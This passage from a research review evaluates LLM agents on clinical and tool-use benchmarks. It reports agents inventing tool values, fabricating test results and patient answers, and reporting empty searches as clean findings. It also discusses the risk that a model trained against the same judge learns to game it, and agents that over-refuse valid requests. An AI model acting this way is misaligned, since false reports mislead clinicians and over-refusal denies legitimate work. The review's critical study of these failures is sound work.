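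Kim and colleagues also had physicians examine answers about 20 published case reports, and hallucination rates varied widely among leading general models. On the task of putting a patient's history in order, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a rate of 24.6%, while its o1, which reasons at length before it answers, had a rate of 0.25%. Studies disagree on whether reasoning generally reduces hallucination. Kim and colleagues found that asking models to think step by step did, but in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps* the reasoning models hallucinated slightly more often than the others, at 68.7% against 64.7%. Jang and colleagues switched reasoning off, so their rates of false and unsupported claims may not hold for models that use it.

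### Adding tools: Manus and OpenManus

None of these experiments gave the models tools. In *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks*, Liu, Carrero and colleagues (2026) compared plain models with Manus, a commercial agent, and OpenManus, an open-source counterpart. Both are general-purpose agents that can browse the web, run code and edit files. The team ran OpenManus on Llama-4-Maverick, a large mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, and also tested that model on its own to show what the agent adds.

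In one benchmark, a model has up to 20 turns to diagnose a patient, played by another model, by asking questions and requesting tests. Llama-4 alone correctly diagnosed 51.4% of 214 cases, and unmodified OpenManus 48.1%. When instructed to act as a physician's assistant and use its tools when unsure, OpenManus reached 60.3%, but the difference from Llama-4 alone was not statistically significant. That version used about 169,000 tokens per case, nearly 12 times as many as Llama-4 alone, and took twice as long.

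On 862 difficult multiple-choice questions, OpenManus did clearly improve the score, from 23.2% to 30.3%, but used about 100 times as many tokens. Manus scored 16.1% on the same questions.

MedGemma, the only small medical model in the text tests, with 27 billion parameters, scored 16.4% on the multiple-choice questions and never reached a diagnosis in the simulated consultations. GPT-4.1 came second on the multiple-choice questions, with 28.8%, but correctly diagnosed only 1.4% of the simulated patients. Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to its safety restrictions. Exam performance is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can complete a task with many steps.

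Reviewers then read OpenManus's reasoning in the consultations and counted two kinds of hallucination. In one, the agent asked the patient a question and later assumed an answer the patient had never given. In the other, it made up the result of a test it had not requested. The original version hallucinated in at least one of these ways in 97% of the 214 cases. The version instructed to use tools did so in 96%, but with fewer hallucinations per case (2.2, compared with 3.4).

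A filter between the agent and the patient, also based on Llama-4, removed many of these hallucinations. Liu and colleagues state that their safeguards dealt with 89.9% of hallucinations, but this figure compares the hallucinations left in the improved version with those the original version produced. Within the improved version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations (83%) across this set of cases and a second set from hospital records. In about a third of the cases, at least one hallucination got through and entered into the diagnosis.

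Nobody counted hallucinations in the plain models, so it is unknown whether the agent's loop causes more of them or only gives them more opportunities to occur. Cases in which a hallucination got through did not end in a wrong diagnosis significantly more often than other cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that an invented finding sometimes led the agent to gather more information, which helped.

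## Invented values in the tool calls of local models

The reviewers who read OpenManus's reasoning counted made-up patient answers and test results, but not mistakes in its tool calls. Tzanis and Klontzas gave nine open-weight models 2,126 written requests and the specifications of 157 tools, and checked the values in every call. They also built another kind of agent, in which a model picks each value from a list instead of writing it.

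### Three kinds of request

The tools are designed for research rather than bedside care. Forty-two of the 157 work with medical images, for example by training a classifier or outlining organs on a scan. The other 115 search databases of drugs and clinical trials or analyse genes, proteins and cells.

The test set had 1,645 complete requests, which stated 6,056 argument values in total, and 174 underspecified requests, which left out a required value. For example, a researcher might want to train a network to outline the liver on CT scans. The training tool requires the folder that holds the scans and also accepts a number of training rounds. "Train it on /data/liver for fifty rounds" is a complete request, but it would be underspecified without the folder.

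The remaining 307 requests were out of scope. Of these, 92 had nothing to do with the tools, and 153 were related to them but were for tasks that no tool could do. The other 62 were for a task that a tool performs, but with input that the tool can't read, such as ultrasound images for a tool that reads only CT.

Each model answered every request once with reasoning on, writing out intermediate steps first, and once with reasoning off. Muse Glimmer 30B has no off setting, so it ran at its lowest reasoning level instead. The models received only the request and the specifications, with no instructions for handling missing values. Tzanis and Klontzas ran none of the tools and scored only the first call, so a model that would have corrected itself after an error message got no credit. They counted any reply without a call as declining.

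### When a value counts as invented

The check for invented values does not catch numbers copied into the wrong argument. It also ignores yes/no settings, so a model can switch on an option nobody asked for and the check will not count it.

The check also sometimes flags a sound value. An independent review of 200 flagged values measured how often this happens, and Tzanis and Klontzas used the result to set lower and upper bounds on the share of each model's calls that contained an invented value. Their headline figure of 5.5% to 19.7% is the range of the lower bounds. The highest upper bound is 27.8%.

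Other evaluators are stricter. *CONFETTI* (2025), a benchmark of tool calls in conversations, uses an LLM judge and requires every value to be explicit in the conversation. If an agent enters an airport code that nobody mentioned, the judge counts it as hallucinated, even if the code is right. In a health-records task, an agent that supplied the code 2160-0 for creatinine from its training would fail CONFETTI's test. It would also fail the one by Tzanis and Klontzas unless the tool's specification listed the code.

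### Does invention fall with size?

The table lists the models by total parameters and gives results as "reasoning off / reasoning on". The last column gives the share of the 174 underspecified requests for which the model made up the missing value.

| Model | Parameters | Fully correct | Calls with an invented value | Missing value invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4B | 80.1% / 83.4% | 16.8–23.7% / 17.3–17.9% | 56% / 16% |
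| Gemma 4 E4B | 8B (4B effective) | 72.7% / 70.4% | 13.2–18.6% / 5.5–5.7% | 7% / 0% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B | 8B (4B effective) | 79.8% / 61.4% | 19.7–27.8% / 8.5–8.8% | 20% / 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26B (4B active) | 81.7% / 83.5% | 13.3–18.8% / 11.0–11.4% | 57% / 9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27B | 91.3% / 88.9% | 7.4–10.4% / 10.0–10.3% | 28% / 18% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B | 83.9% / 86.6% | 9.6–13.5% / 13.0–13.4% | 62% / 31% |
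| Muse Glimmer 30B | 30B | 90.0% / 85.8% | 10.4–14.7% / 18.6–19.2% | 11% / 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35B (3B active) | 87.6% / 89.7% | 9.9–13.9% / 9.6–10.0% | 49% / 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B | 74B (9B active) | 79.4% / 87.9% | 15.5–21.8% / 13.0–13.4% | 52% / 9% |

A complete request counted as fully correct if the model called the right tool, entered every stated value correctly and left no required argument empty, and an out-of-scope request counted if the model declined it. Values that the request did not mention did not affect this score, so a fully correct call could still contain an invented one. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning had the best score, 91.3%, yet at least 7.4% of its calls contained an invented value.

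No model called a tool that didn't exist. Both Gemma models and the smaller Nemotron used argument names that the tool didn't have, in 19 to 53 calls per setting. Most invented values were for options that the user had never specified, such as a file path or a number that controls training.

With reasoning off, invented values become less common as model size increases, up to a point. The lower bounds are 13% to 20% for the three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and 7% to 13% for the five with 26 to 35 billion. The 74-billion-parameter Nemotron is the exception, at 15.5%. It is the most compressed of the nine models. Its 24-gigabyte file has fewer than three bits per parameter, while most of the others used about eight. Compression may have offset some of the benefit of its size.

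The pattern disappears when reasoning is on. A model with 8 billion parameters has the lowest rate, and one with 30 billion has the highest. The two 8-billion-parameter models have low rates partly because they make few calls.

Comparing models from the same family removes some of the differences in training. Among the Qwen3.5 models, going from 4 to 27 billion parameters lowered the rate of invented values from at least 16.8% to at least 7.4% without reasoning, and from about 17% to 10% with it. The two Gemma models invented values equally often without reasoning, but with reasoning the larger one did so twice as often. The larger Nemotron did better than the smaller one without reasoning and worse with it. Larger size therefore clearly helped in only one of the three families. Newer models were not necessarily better either. Qwen3.8-27B is newer than Qwen3.5-27B and the same size, but it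 filled in missing values about twice as often.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning had little consistent effect on accuracy. It raised the share of fully correct requests for five models and lowered it for four. With reasoning, the rate of invented values clearly fell for four models and clearly rose for Muse Glimmer 30B. For the other four, the ranges overlap.

With reasoning on, eight of the nine models made up missing values less often, and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's rate fell from 49% to 11%. Requests also took longer, averaging 2.6 to 26.1 seconds with reasoning and 1.1 to 9.2 seconds without it.

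Earlier work found that reasoning makes tool errors more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote a question for each of 296 tools, then withheld that tool and offered either an irrelevant one or none. When given an irrelevant tool, Qwen3-8B used it or made one up 36.2% of the time without reasoning and 56.8% with it. Qwen3-32B did so 46.6% and 50.7% of the time, so the larger model was not reliably better. The team also trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to use tools, one with written reasoning and one without. When offered no tool, the original model made one up in 34.8% of cases, the version trained without reasoning in 41.4%, and the version trained with reasoning in 90.2%.

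Tzanis and Klontzas found the opposite in six of the nine models they tested, which declined more out-of-scope requests with reasoning on. Their models are newer, and developers may have trained them better to handle such requests. Because the results conflict, a hospital should test the reasoning setting on its own tools rather than assume that it helps.

### Filling in what the user left out

Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning invented the missing value in 62.1% of the underspecified requests, the highest share of any model. In another 22 cases, it reused a value that the request gave for something else. The largest Nemotron without reasoning did this 47 times. Counting both invented and reused values, the largest Nemotron filled in the missing value in 79% of cases and Qwen3.8-27B in 75%.

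*The Semantic Training Gap* (2026) shows how such a guess can lead to a false report. It describes an agent that used Qwen3-32B to analyse factory production data through tools that took identifiers as free text. When the agent looked up defects at a bonding station, it searched for "BOND-1", which did not exist. The search returned nothing, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent. Over 72 calls, it made up 43% of the identifiers. A search with the wrong laboratory code fails in the same way when it returns an empty list.

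The language models handled at most 5.7% of the underspecified requests correctly, but that figure understates their performance, and the rate at which they invented values is a fairer measure. A response counted as correct only if the model called the right tool and left the missing argument empty. A model that asked the user for the folder instead was marked wrong, although many users would prefer to be asked. Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning scored 0%, but the number of calls it made implies that it answered about 105 of the 174 requests without calling a tool, and some of those replies may have been sensible questions.

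Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, did give credit for asking for missing information, and they tested the large proprietary models that Tzanis and Klontzas left out. Their tasks come in pairs, such as a full set of instructions and the same set with one value removed. The agent has to carry out the complete version and refuse or ask in the incomplete one. On pairs with a missing value, Gemini 3.1 Pro got both versions right 69.4% of the time, GPT-5.5 60.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 55.3%. When Gemini 3.1 Pro could do the complete version, it still failed to refuse or ask in 24% of the incomplete ones.

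These are general office tasks, so the percentages cannot be compared with those of the local models, but they show that large models also proceed without the information they need. Across all 17 models, an agent that completed the full version of a task was no more likely to stop when it should.

### Picking from a list instead of writing

Most of a tool call consists of choices, because the tools come from a fixed list and nearly every value a correct call needs is in the request or the specification, or follows from the request by a fixed rule such as a unit conversion. Tzanis and Klontzas therefore replaced the language model with a decision model. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) defines a decision model as one that reads a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one pass, without generating text.

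The best-known decision model is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Its weights are not public, so Tzanis and Klontzas used six open decision models with 4 to 35 billion parameters, all based on Qwen3.5. A decision model can be very similar to an ordinary language model. *Releasing the Inner Jev* (2026) describes a method that gives an open language model a multiple-choice question, reads the probability it assigns to each option, and rescales the probabilities to better reflect how often the model is right. Models used this way did about as well as Jev without further training.

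Tzanis and Klontzas call the result a System 1 agent, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive judgement. It would handle the request about liver scans as follows:

1. The agent asks the decision model which tool fits. The options are all the tools in the catalogue and "none of these". If the two likeliest tools are within 0.3 of each other in probability, a second question shows their argument names and asks which tool has a place for the values in the request.
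2. A yes/no question asks whether the chosen tool can do what the researcher wants. If the probability of "yes" is below 0.5, the agent declines.
3. Ordinary code, called the compiler, turns each of the tool's arguments into a question. For the folder, it finds /data/liver in the request and offers it alongside "not specified". For the number of rounds, it converts "fifty" to 50 and offers that. For a yes/no setting, the options are on, off and not mentioned.
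4. The decision model gives each option a probability. The agent fills in an optional argument only if the probability reaches 0.7. If two arguments claim the same value, another question asks which of them it belongs to.
5. If a required value is missing or uncertain, the agent shows the user a fixed prompt with the argument's name and description, and waits for the value. Otherwise it sends the call.

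A typical request takes about 12 questions. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that decision models put nearly all the probability on one option even when several are right. For arguments that accept several items, the compiler therefore prompts the model for one item at a time until the model picks "no further item".

The best System 1 agent was fully correct on 93.9% of requests, compared with 91.3% for the best language model. A simple program that matched words without any model managed 10.9%. Five of the six decision models are based on language models that Tzanis and Klontzas also tested as ordinary agents, which makes it possible to compare the two approaches at the same size:

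| Decision model | Fully correct | Base model | Base model as an ordinary agent (reasoning off / on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| decider-4b | 81.4% | Qwen3.5-4B | 80.1% / 83.4% |
| pplx-decider-flash | 89.8% | Qwen3.5-4B | 80.1% / 83.4% |
| Clef | 91.1% | Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% / 88.9% |
| pplx-decider-27b | 93.9% | Qwen3.5-27B | 91.3% / 88.9% |
| decider-35b-a3b | 86.7% | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 87.6% / 89.7% |

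Only the two pplx-decider models, from Perplexity, beat their base model in both settings. Multiple choice alone therefore does not make an agent more accurate, and the decision model's training matters a great deal. pplx-decider-flash, which has 4 billion parameters and needs little memory, did better than decider-35b-a3b and about as well as Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with reasoning on.

The advantage came mainly from choosing the right tool and declining when no tool was suitable. The best System 1 agent filled 97.0% of the stated values correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B without reasoning filled 97.2%.

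### Wrong choices among real options

The System 1 agents made 10,888 calls, none of which contained an invented value. The design makes this almost certain, because the agents can use only the options that the compiler offers, and the check accepts any of them. The result therefore confirms only that the software works as intended.

Almeida (2026), the founder of TypeSafe AI, wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that Jev "can't" hallucinate. Cornelißen (2026), in the German trade article *Jev*, replied that the design rules out values of the wrong type but not hallucinations. In tool calls, inventing a value is different from choosing the wrong one. In the creatinine question, the invented date of 1 March would never be an option, but 3 March, the day of admission, would be listed next to 5 March. An agent that picked 3 March would search the wrong period with a value that looks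 grounded.

Such mistakes were uncommon in the tests. Each System 1 agent filled in a missing required value with another value from the request in 2 to 6 of 174 cases. In 22 calls, the agents entered a value in the wrong format, for example where the tool requires an identifier with a set pattern.

The local models had more trouble with tools that rely on identifiers. In searches of the clinical trials registry, they filled in 82.9% of the values correctly on average, compared with 95.4% for the language models with reasoning and 88.2% for those without. Hospital records also contain many identifiers, so this weakness may matter more on a ward than in an imaging laboratory.

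*Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) suggests that Jev may also make errors on tasks that take many steps. Jev does well when it can judge the right option from the information in front of it, but on its own it solved only 31% of the games in ALFWorld, where the player carries out household tasks through text. Most of the requests that Tzanis and Klontzas wrote need a single call, which suits a decision model.

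Errors can also be hard to explain. Willison (2026) points out in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a decision model returns a number without giving reasons. A hospital can store every question with its options and probabilities, and replay the run exactly, but the record will not show why the model selected 3 March. Trying again will not correct the mistake, because the same input always gives the same output on the same system.

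### Declining too often or too rarely

The table pairs the share of out-of-scope requests that an agent declined with the share of complete requests for which it made no call.

| Agent | Out-of-scope requests declined | Complete requests left without a call |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B, reasoning on | 97.4% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning on | 96.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, reasoning off | 93.8% | 13.7% |
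| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning off | 80.8% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning off | 41.4% | at most 1.0% |
| pplx-decider-27b (System 1) | 91.2% | 1.0% |

The smaller Nemotron declined nearly all the impossible requests, which no tool could serve, but also more than a third of the possible ones. Qwen3.8-27B nearly always made a tool call, even for most of the impossible requests. The six System 1 agents declined 87.0% to 94.5% of the impossible requests and made no call for 1.0% to 3.3% of the possible ones.

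Part of this advantage probably comes from the procedure rather than the decision model. A System 1 agent has to consider "none of these" and then whether the chosen tool is suitable, while the language models had no such step. A developer could add both questions to an ordinary agent.

Both kinds of agent often failed to notice when a tool could not read the input in a request. On average, the System 1 agents declined 57.3% of such requests, while the language models declined 51.1% with reasoning and 44.4% without. In a hospital, this is the most worrying type of out-of-scope request, because a program may well return a plausible measurement from the wrong kind of scan.

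### From research tools to patient care

A doctor's question differs from these requests in ways that favour a language model. Researchers who train a network usually state the settings they want, but a doctor who asks about creatinine does not give its LOINC code, and a System 1 agent cannot supply the code from memory. The tool's specification would have to list it, or another tool would have to look it up. Tzanis and Klontzas left values that require outside knowledge out of their answer key, so their accuracy figures do not show how much this limitation would lower accuracy. A System 1 agent also writes no text, so a hospital would still need a language model or a person to turn the fetched readings into a written answer, and either could introduce unsupported claims.

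Tzanis and Klontzas designed the method, wrote most of the test requests and took the other 123 from two of their earlier systems. To guard against tuning their agent to the test, they developed it on separate requests and froze the code before the final evaluation. They also published the requests and all the models' answers. Two of their scoring rules were debatable, but changing them altered only one of 324 comparisons.

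The lack of instructions is a more serious reason for doubt. The System 1 agents follow a rule to ask for missing values, but the language models had no such instruction. Adding one to the prompt might have reduced their guessing, though Yin and colleagues saw only marginal gains from prompts of this kind on their own benchmark.

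## Questions answered from patient records, and a small model trained for them

Tzanis and Klontzas scored each agent's first tool call but never ran it, so their results do not show how well an agent uses the data a call returns. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) let agents search real hospital records and scored both the records they found and the answers they gave. In May 2026, Knorr and colleagues reported using this benchmark to train a model with 8 billion parameters. Its share of correct answers rose from 19.7% to 76.7%, well above the proprietary models they tested, which had no comparable preparation. They concluded that open models had lacked specialization rather than capacity.

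### The questions and the records

FHIR-AgentBench has 2,931 questions about 100 patients. The patients' records are a public sample of MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records of intensive-care patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, converted to FHIR. The questions come from EHRSQL, an earlier collection to which more than 200 healthcare professionals contributed. Each is about one patient, for example how often doctors prescribed famotidine during the last hospital visit. EHRSQL pairs every question with a database query, and Lee and colleagues ran adapted versions of these queries on the original hospital tables to get the correct answers.

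EHRSQL had tidied its data, for example by lowercasing drug names. Lee and colleagues undid this, so an agent has to handle spellings such as "LORazepam". They also kept the roughly 24% of questions that have no matching entry in the record, so an agent can't assume there is always something to find.

A patient has about 9,000 FHIR resources on average, and the full record runs to about 3 million tokens, far more than the models could read at once. Yet 80% of the questions need two resources or fewer. Each agent had up to two of three tools. The first lets an agent write its own FHIR search. The second, the retriever, fetches every resource of one type for a patient, or a single resource by its identifier. The third runs Python code on the fetched data. Some agents had one chance to retrieve data, while others could continue over several turns.

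### Finding the record and reading it

An agent can answer wrongly because it never found the right record or because it misread it, and the final answer does not show which. Lee and colleagues therefore listed the resources needed for each question and calculated two further scores:

retrieval precision = needed resources retrieved / all resources retrieved

retrieval recall = needed resources retrieved / all needed resources

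If the answer is in one Observation and the agent fetches all 500 of the patient's Observations, recall is 100% and precision is 0.2%. The agent still has to find the answer among the 500.

The table shows the 2025 results for o4-mini, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size. An LLM judge graded the final answers for correctness, and its grades matched people's on 97% of 500 answers.

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Correct answers |
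|---|---|---|---|
| One retrieval, own FHIR search | 46% | 43% | 25% |
| One retrieval, retriever | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One retrieval, retriever and code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Several turns, retriever | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Several turns, retriever and code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Using code made the largest difference. Over several turns, it raised the share of correct answers from 20% to 50%, although recall fell slightly. Without code, Llama-3.3-70B retrieved 80% of the needed resources but answered only 16% of the questions correctly.

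The choice of model mattered less than the design. With the best design, Qwen3-32B (about 32 billion parameters) scored 47%, Llama-3.3-70B 46% and Gemini 2.5 Flash (size undisclosed) 44%. All four models are now old, so the scores are useful mainly as a baseline.

The best agent's results also varied by type of record. It correctly answered 74% of the questions with no matching record, 37% of those about Observations and 14% of those about medications. Prescriptions in these records often point to a separate Medication resource instead of naming the drug, and the agents often failed to follow the link.

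### How an empty list becomes a false claim

One of the failures that Lee and colleagues document begins with a reasonable search. The question is when a patient's respiratory rate was first below 23 breaths per minute "today", which is 31 December 2133 because de-identification moved the dates into the future. It went wrong as follows:

1. The agent wrote a search for Observations with four values: the patient's number, the code 9279-1, and the start and end of 31 December 2133. The code is the standard LOINC code for respiratory rate, but these records use a local code, 220210.
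2. The search was well formed, so the server ran it and returned an empty list without an error.
3. The agent reported that "No such observation was found today."
4. The record in fact contains a rate of 21 at two in the morning.

The agent's sentence accurately describes its search, but a doctor will read it as a statement about the patient and conclude either that nobody measured the respiratory rate or that it stayed at 23 or above all day. The record contradicts both conclusions, so the sentence is a hallucinated claim. A judge who compared the sentence only with the empty list the agent received would call it faithful, so an evaluator needs the complete record to catch the error.

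The tool call looks nearly perfect, since the agent chose the right tool and filled in three of four values correctly. The code counts as invented under Tzanis and Klontzas's rule, even though it is correct in the international catalogue. Retrieval recall is zero, but precision is unaffected because Lee and colleagues leave out cases in which an agent retrieves nothing although there was something to find. This exclusion may help explain why the agent that wrote its own searches has the highest precision in the table.

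Such searches missed most of the data. On questions about Observations, o4-mini's average recall was 9% when it wrote its own searches and 41% when it made a single retrieval by type. Lee and Bach (2025) later wrote in *Introducing FHIR-AgentBench* that the failures "were rarely simple hallucinations" and came mostly from the structure of FHIR. That describes the cause well, but the doctor still receives a false statement about the patient.

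Fetching all of a patient's records of one type avoids searching with the wrong code, but an agent can still look in the wrong place. One agent was asked how many times a patient had had ostomy output (waste collected through a surgical opening) since a certain date. It fetched the patient's Procedures, found no match and answered 0. The right answer was 68, but the hospital stores these measurements as Observations. Another agent fetched the right prescriptions but looked for famotidine in a field that these records do not use, and answered 0 instead of 1. A zero may be more misleading than "not found" because it reads like the result of a count.

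A failed search can also produce the right answer when the chart contains too little evidence. In *PatientFlowSynth*, Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) asked agents whether synthetic patient charts supported a claim, refuted it, gave conflicting evidence or contained too little evidence. Some questions referred to a "completed" visit, but FHIR records such a visit as "finished". In 900 charts with too little evidence for the main claim, GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary model of undisclosed size, failed to retrieve the visit 239 times, presumably because it often searched for the wrong word. When the prompt included the correct term, it retrieved the visit every time.

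The agent nevertheless did worse on those 900 charts, correctly labelling 29% as having insufficient evidence, down from 49%. Of the 226 labels that changed from right to wrong, 170 were in cases where the agent now retrieved a visit it had previously missed. It had probably got many of the earlier labels right only because it found nothing, and it misread the records once it had them. An agent can therefore gain points by searching badly on a benchmark where a quarter of the answers are empty.

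### How the small model learned

Knorr and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Their agent retrieves records by type and filters them in Python, so it never searches by code or date. The prompt contains four short rules. One requires every claim to trace back to printed output or a computation, and another tells the agent to print a sample when it is unsure how a resource is laid out. A sample could have prevented the error about respiratory rate by showing the local code.

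The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. Nobody shows the model a correct sequence of steps. For each question, training works like this:

1. The model makes eight attempts.
2. An LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct (72 billion parameters), compares each final answer with the right one. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and in the required format, and 0 otherwise.
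3. The software compares each reward with those of the other attempts: advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
4. It adjusts the model so that the text and code from attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those from attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

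Knorr and colleagues compared three versions of this procedure. The basic version reached 64% after 3,000 training steps. The second let the model raise the probability of unlikely words faster, which made little difference (62%). The third also removed questions on which all eight attempts had the same result, and reached 77%.

The model first learned to answer that no record existed. Of the 424 questions in the evaluation, 110 have no matching record, so an agent that always gave this answer would score 26%, more than the untrained model scored. Later the model learned to work with the data, but it began to make some mistakes on the questions with no matching record. The reward was the same whether the agent had searched carefully and found nothing or had looked in the wrong place. Knorr and colleagues report correctness by resource type, but this breakdown does not show how many of the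 remaining wrong answers were false reports that the record contained nothing.

### Scores before and after training

The table gives the share of the 424 questions that each model answered correctly. The team reports pass@5 only for the Qwen models.

| Model | Parameters | Correct answers | Pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 11.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14B | 32.5% | 53.8% |
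| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini | undisclosed | 46.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | undisclosed | 51.9% | – |
| GLM-5 | 744B (40B active) | 58.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 8B | 76.7% | 79.7% |

Training nearly quadrupled the small model's score and taught it to finish within six turns, while the untrained Qwen models could take up to 12. Questions about medications remained the hardest.

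Part of the improvement is in consistency. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered 47.2% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts, but its average accuracy was only 19.7%. After training, the two figures were almost the same. The trained model also solved many questions that the untrained one had failed on all five attempts. It still got about a fifth of the questions wrong every time, so asking again would rarely correct an error.

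The same judge provided the training rewards and the final evaluation scores, so the model could have learned to score well without answering correctly. A physician agreed with the judge on 96.2% of the 424 answers, but those answers came from the version that scored 64%, not the best one. Most answers are short facts, such as a date or a count, which leaves little room to mislead the judge. This could have changed the final score by a few points, but it could hardly explain a gain of 57 points.

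### Whether the other models had an equal chance

Knorr, Bremer and Schweingruber (2026) write in *FHIR Agents*, a summary on their institute's website, that the trained model outperforms "much larger commercial systems". Of the models it was compared with, only GLM-5 has a published size, and it is open-weight. The two closed models, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, are not their providers' flagships, so the result does not show how the best closed models of 2026 would perform.

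The models ran in the same system with the same tools, but only Qwen3-8B had been trained on the benchmark. The short prompt may also have lowered the other models' scores. Lee and colleagues included worked examples in their prompts, and Qwen3-32B scored 47% in their tests, compared with 39.3% in Knorr and colleagues' tests. o4-mini's score fell less, from 50% to 46.9%. The two teams used different judges, and Knorr and colleagues used fewer questions, so the prompt may not explain the whole difference.

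The software around a model can greatly affect its scores. Outside this benchmark, *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) ran five open-weight models in five agent programs on 107 medical tasks. The choice of program, including how well it suited the model, explained about a quarter of the variation in scores. Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 26 billion parameters, answered 49% of questions about long patient histories correctly in one program and 77% in another.

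Other agents improved greatly once developers adapted them to the data. Lee and Bach report that they raised their agent's correct answers on FHIR-AgentBench from 50% to 80% by using an automated system to revise it in response to its failures. They don't name the model or describe the method in detail, and the figure comes from a company promoting its own product. Cuturrufo and colleagues give a clearer example, in which they tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Luna and Terra, on edited records from the same public sample of MIMIC-IV. When the prompt included the full rules for interpreting each record's status, fully correct responses rose from 63% to 97% for Luna and from 63% to 99% for Terra.

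These results support the view that specialization matters, but they show that larger or proprietary models can be specialized too, sometimes with a page of instructions. The 77% result shows that a specialized small model can beat models that were not specialized for the task. How it would compare with a large model specialized in the same way is unknown.

### Practice on the same kinds of question

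The 2,931 questions come from only 80 templates, such as "How many times was patient X prescribed drug Y?", with an average of about 37 questions per template. The benchmark has no official training set, and Knorr and colleagues do not say how they separated their training questions from the 424 used for evaluation. If they split the questions at random, the model would have trained on nearly every template and every patient in the test.

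This would not make the result worthless, because doctors also ask the same kinds of question again and again. But it would mean that the score says little about new kinds of question. Frew, Bheda and Tripp (2026), in *FHIRPath-QA*, tested this directly with the same patients and 61 templates adapted from EHRSQL. Their models write one query in FHIRPath, a language for extracting data from FHIR records, and ordinary software runs it. The team fine-tuned three OpenAI models of undisclosed size on examples of correct queries and then tested them in three ways:

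- On new wordings of familiar questions, GPT-4o-mini improved from 27% to 79%.
- On four templates that the team had left out of training, all three models improved.
- On five templates that required types of resource absent from training, accuracy fell below that of the untrained models.

The models had therefore learned more than a list of questions, but this learning did not extend to unfamiliar parts of the record and may have replaced some of their general knowledge of FHIR. Frew and colleagues trained their models on examples of correct queries, and a model trained by reinforcement learning might generalize differently. Knorr and colleagues did not report a test of this kind.

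### Specialization or capacity

The untrained Qwen3 models allow an unusually clean comparison of sizes because they belong to one family and generation. Their scores rose with each increase in size, from 11.1% at 4 billion parameters to 39.3% at 32 billion. Size therefore matters for an untrained agent, but training the 8-billion-parameter model improved its score far more than switching to an untrained model four times as large.

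Training may also reduce the advantage of larger models. Frew and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini initially answered 25% of the questions in clinicians' wording correctly, and the smaller GPT-4.1-nano 2%. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 73% and 67%, narrowing the gap from 23 points to 6. Knorr and colleagues trained only the 8-billion-parameter model and left it to future work to test whether the method also helps one with 32 billion, so it is not yet known whether the trained model stopped at 77% because of its size.

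Reinforcement learning also works only if the model sometimes succeeds. In *World Feedback for Clinical Agents*, Mantravadi, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) trained the same Qwen3-8B on a revised version of MedAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents also place orders in the record. Before training, the model never succeeded on 10 of the 20 types of task. Three types required exact clinical codes that the model could not discover by trial and error. Reinforcement learning alone reached 18.2%, while training on correct examples reached 34.1%.

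FHIR-AgentBench suited the method better because Qwen3-8B could already solve nearly half of the questions in at least one of five attempts, and the agent can find local codes by printing a record. It is therefore plausible that a lack of specialization limited performance when looking up facts in a familiar record system. This conclusion does not extend to every task on patient records, and the base model's capacity determines which abilities training can specialize.

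### Another hospital's server

Knorr and colleagues say the model learns how data are organized in one specific server. This helps at the hospital where it trained, but some of what it learned could be wrong elsewhere. A model trained to search for respiratory rate under one hospital's label might find nothing at a hospital that uses a different one, and report that nobody had measured it. The model tends to inspect samples, which could help it adapt, but the published tests all use the same 100 patients and the same conversion to FHIR.

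Knorr and colleagues say that other hospitals could adapt the training procedure, which is a weaker claim than saying the trained model would work there unchanged. A new hospital would need a FHIR server to use in training and a large set of questions with verified answers. It could produce the answers as Lee and colleagues did, by running queries on the database behind the server, but someone who knows that database would have to write and check the queries. To keep patient data inside the hospital during training, it would also need hardware to run the judge, which is nine times the size of the model being trained.

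The retrieval tool might also need to change. Knorr and colleagues acknowledge that fetching every resource of a given type will not scale efficiently to large patient populations, and they propose that a future agent learn to plan its searches. An agent that searches by code and date would have less data to sort, but a wrong code could again return an empty list.

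## Record tasks that require changes, and what happens when tools fail

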